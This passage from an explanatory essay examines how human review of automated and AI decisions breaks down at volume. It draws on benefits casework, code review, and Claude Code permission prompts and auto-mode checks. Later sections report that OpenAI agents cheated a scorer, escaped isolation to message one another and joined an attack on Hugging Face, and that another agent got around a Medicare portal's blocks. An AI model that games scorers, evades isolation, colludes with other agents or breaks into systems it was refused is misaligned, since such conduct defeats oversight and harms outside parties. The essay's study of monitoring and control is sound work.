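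In 30 seconds, she could notice a payment of €62,000 a month, but she would miss a back payment that the system had counted as regular income, because the summary would contain the same mistake. The six-item checklist takes two minutes and the three questions take three, so she wouldn't have time for either. Recording her own decision before she sees the recommendation won't help much if she hasn't had time to reach a decision.

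Review time can fall to 30 seconds without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose the invented office takes over the claims of nine others of the same size but keeps its 83 hours of review time a week. It now has 30 seconds for each of 10,000 weekly recommendations, 500 of them wrong, but its managers could still truthfully write that a person reviews every one.

The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had little time to decide. On 23 March, one crew's screen showed a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew shot it down, and both men on board died. An investigation by Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew checked for an electronic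 identification signal but received none, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew, so their training made firing the normal response to the system's classification. The benefits office can choose a safer default. If a caseworker runs out of time on a refusal, the file can stay in the queue until somebody reads it.

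### The effort of correcting a mistake

Rejecting a recommendation usually takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether that extra work changes people's decisions. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures. Half only had to mark any figure they thought was wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one.

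Those who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The abstract emphasises the wrong figures people accepted, which makes the design sound more harmful than the results suggest. The extra effort seems mainly to have made people want stronger evidence before rejecting a figure, like the "less suspicious" staff in the earlier table.

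The workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven figures, the ones that counted towards the results. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. These were lay people doing a short task, and no group worked without suggestions, but a caseworker hurrying through benefit claims will probably also find misread digits more often than misapplied rules.

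The effort of correcting a decision matters more when reviewers have less time per file. In the pre-mortem, staff imagined that an override took ten minutes. That is as long as two ordinary reviews at five minutes per file, but as long as 20 at 30 seconds per file. At the faster pace, a caseworker who overrides three files uses the time needed to review 60 others.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. The benefits office could let a caseworker flag a file with one click and leave the new calculation to a colleague. Nobody has tested this on benefit decisions. Judging by the experiment's results, the caseworker would probably flag more correct recommendations as well, so the colleague should be free to restore the original recommendation.

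### Twice as much code to review

Software companies have already had to review much more work with a limited number of people. Developers propose changes to a program in a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

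The company reached the goal after ten months. Compared with early 2025, each active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests, and the company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
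| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 before, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number without any human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

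The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes (the revert rate) fell a little. Neither figure proves that review stayed as effective. The merge rate has the same weakness as the agreement rate. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a defect, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Some defects appear only after the study period, and others only make the code harder to maintain. The revert rate can also fall just because the number of pull requests grows. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had risen 1.4 times while all pull requests had risen 1.8 times.

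He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also checked whether developers soon had to repair AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging it, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. To measure how many defects reviewers caught, though, the company would have had to seed errors or do second readings, as the benefits office does.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. Other evidence is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than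 those written by people.

Whether a pull request gets human review may depend more on how much its contributor submits than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Among people who run fleets of coding agents, the review rate was about 50% before they used agents, already lower than for others, and later fell below 30%. In projects active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the drop came from changes in which projects were active.

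### Approving an agent's commands

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands, editing files and searching the web. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

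Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous request. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, at one point in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may have occurred because testers who approve quickly could also get through more requests.

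Many users stop reading permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and in most cases the rule was broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in human review doing poorly. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but the article doesn't give the share of harmless commands it blocked in the experiment, which is the equivalent of the wrong override rate. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Still, they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so ordinary users could catch three times as many and still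 miss most of them.

### Seventy thousand messages and one break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on tasks that involved breaking into software. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

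Reading 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Ten seconds would rarely be enough, because METR's investigators found the messages hard to interpret without extensive context. There were also about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). One million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every record were that long, reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours.

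An auditor could have discovered that something was wrong by reading a small random sample. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack, so the chance that a random ten would include none of these was about 1 in 10,000. She might not have understood the ones she found, but the agents were supposed to be isolated, so a single message between them was reason enough to stop the test. However, she would first have had to know where the agents were leaving their messages.

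Reading at random is far less useful when the problem is a single event. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
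|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after a review covering "billions" of runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency finds the email in a daily check of its inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

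Somebody who read 10,000 runs chosen at random from a billion would have had a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing the one behind the Medicare breach. An automatic alert would have been more useful, because it could have detected the agent's attempts to get past the portal's blocks. Australia's prime minister said that the portal had blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). OpenAI could pause any run in which an agent keeps trying after an outside website has refused it access.

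Volume can explain why OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in, but not why it took another 29 days to tell the agency. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, though it could not have known that in advance. The government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the break-in.

### Ways to use the same 83 hours

Suppose the enlarged benefits office can't hire anyone and has to choose how to spend its 83 hours on 10,000 recommendations. The table assumes that staff given five minutes per recommendation perform as they did in the baseline week, catching 60% of errors and overturning 3.2% of correct recommendations. With 30 seconds, they catch 10% and overturn 1%. As before, the system's less confident recommendations make up 40% of the total and contain 88% of the errors. The last row adds a second program that selects 1,000 files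 containing 60% of the errors.

| Use of the 83 hours | Errors in the files staff read | Errors caught | Right ones overturned | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on all 10,000 files | 500 | 50 | 95 | 545 |
| 5 minutes on a random 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 500 |
| 5 minutes on 1,000 low-confidence files | 110 | 66 | 28 | 462 |
| 5 minutes on 1,000 files chosen by a screening program | 300 | 180 | 22 | 342 |

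On these assumptions, a quick look at every file is worse than no review. Choosing files by risk works better than choosing them at random. The office should also review a small random sample, because only that can show how many errors remain in the files not chosen for risk.

The office can also ask staff for fewer but more important approvals. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of requests to run individual commands but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They evidently read the plans, but the higher rate doesn't show that they notice more dangers, since they may just want something different. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once without approving each step, but reviewing every item himself when the work affects other teams. In the benefits office, the equivalent of a plan is a rule, so a senior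 caseworker could spend a day checking how the system applies the April savings limit to test claims before the system applies it to thousands of real ones.

People don't need to approve dangerous actions that the system can't take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) as safe, but each added capability needs new settings. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be separate from one another, but they left messages in a shared store of software packages.

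Limiting the speed of decisions reduces the damage done before anyone notices a fault. If a rule change caused the enlarged office to make 500 more wrong decisions a week and nobody noticed for 54 days, about 3,900 of them would have gone out. Processing claims at half the speed would halve that number, but claimants would wait longer for their money. Holding each refusal for two days before posting it would harm claimants less and give an auditor a chance to stop a bad batch. In an experiment with thousands of AI agents, the only drawback of a slower pace may be a later result.

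### Relying on the screening program

Automated screening did best in the table, but it makes the supervisor depend on a second system. METR had this problem in its own investigation. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. A summary of one deceptive action did not make clear that the action was malicious.

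The investigators knew that the agents were often unreliable and checked what they could, but they still had to defer to them substantially. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They were right that they could not have finished the work in the time available without AI. Jovchevski and colleagues would probably not call them biased, because the workload left them little choice, but any errors in the analysis would be just as hard to find either way.

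Having a person review what an automated check allows may catch few additional errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the check allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch. The testers worked without the check's help, and people who knew that a command had already passed might review it even less carefully.

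Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The agent also resumes asking for permission if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The user then has to judge requests from an agent that keeps attempting risky actions. A user who now rarely sees requests may read them more carefully than someone who has already approved 50, but the experiment didn't test that.

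At the benefits office, the most dangerous failure would be one that affects both the system and the screening program. Suppose the savings limit changes in April and neither has the new figure. The system makes 500 more errors a week and the screening program flags none of them, so caseworkers see no more errors than before in the files they read. The weekly check of 50 random files suggested earlier for automated recommendations would help here too. If the files came from the 9,000 that weren't flagged, the second reader would normally find about one error, but about four after the change. The check would take her about four hours. The office should also insert its seeded errors before the screening program, instead of directly into a caseworker's queue, to measure how many get past both the program and the caseworker.
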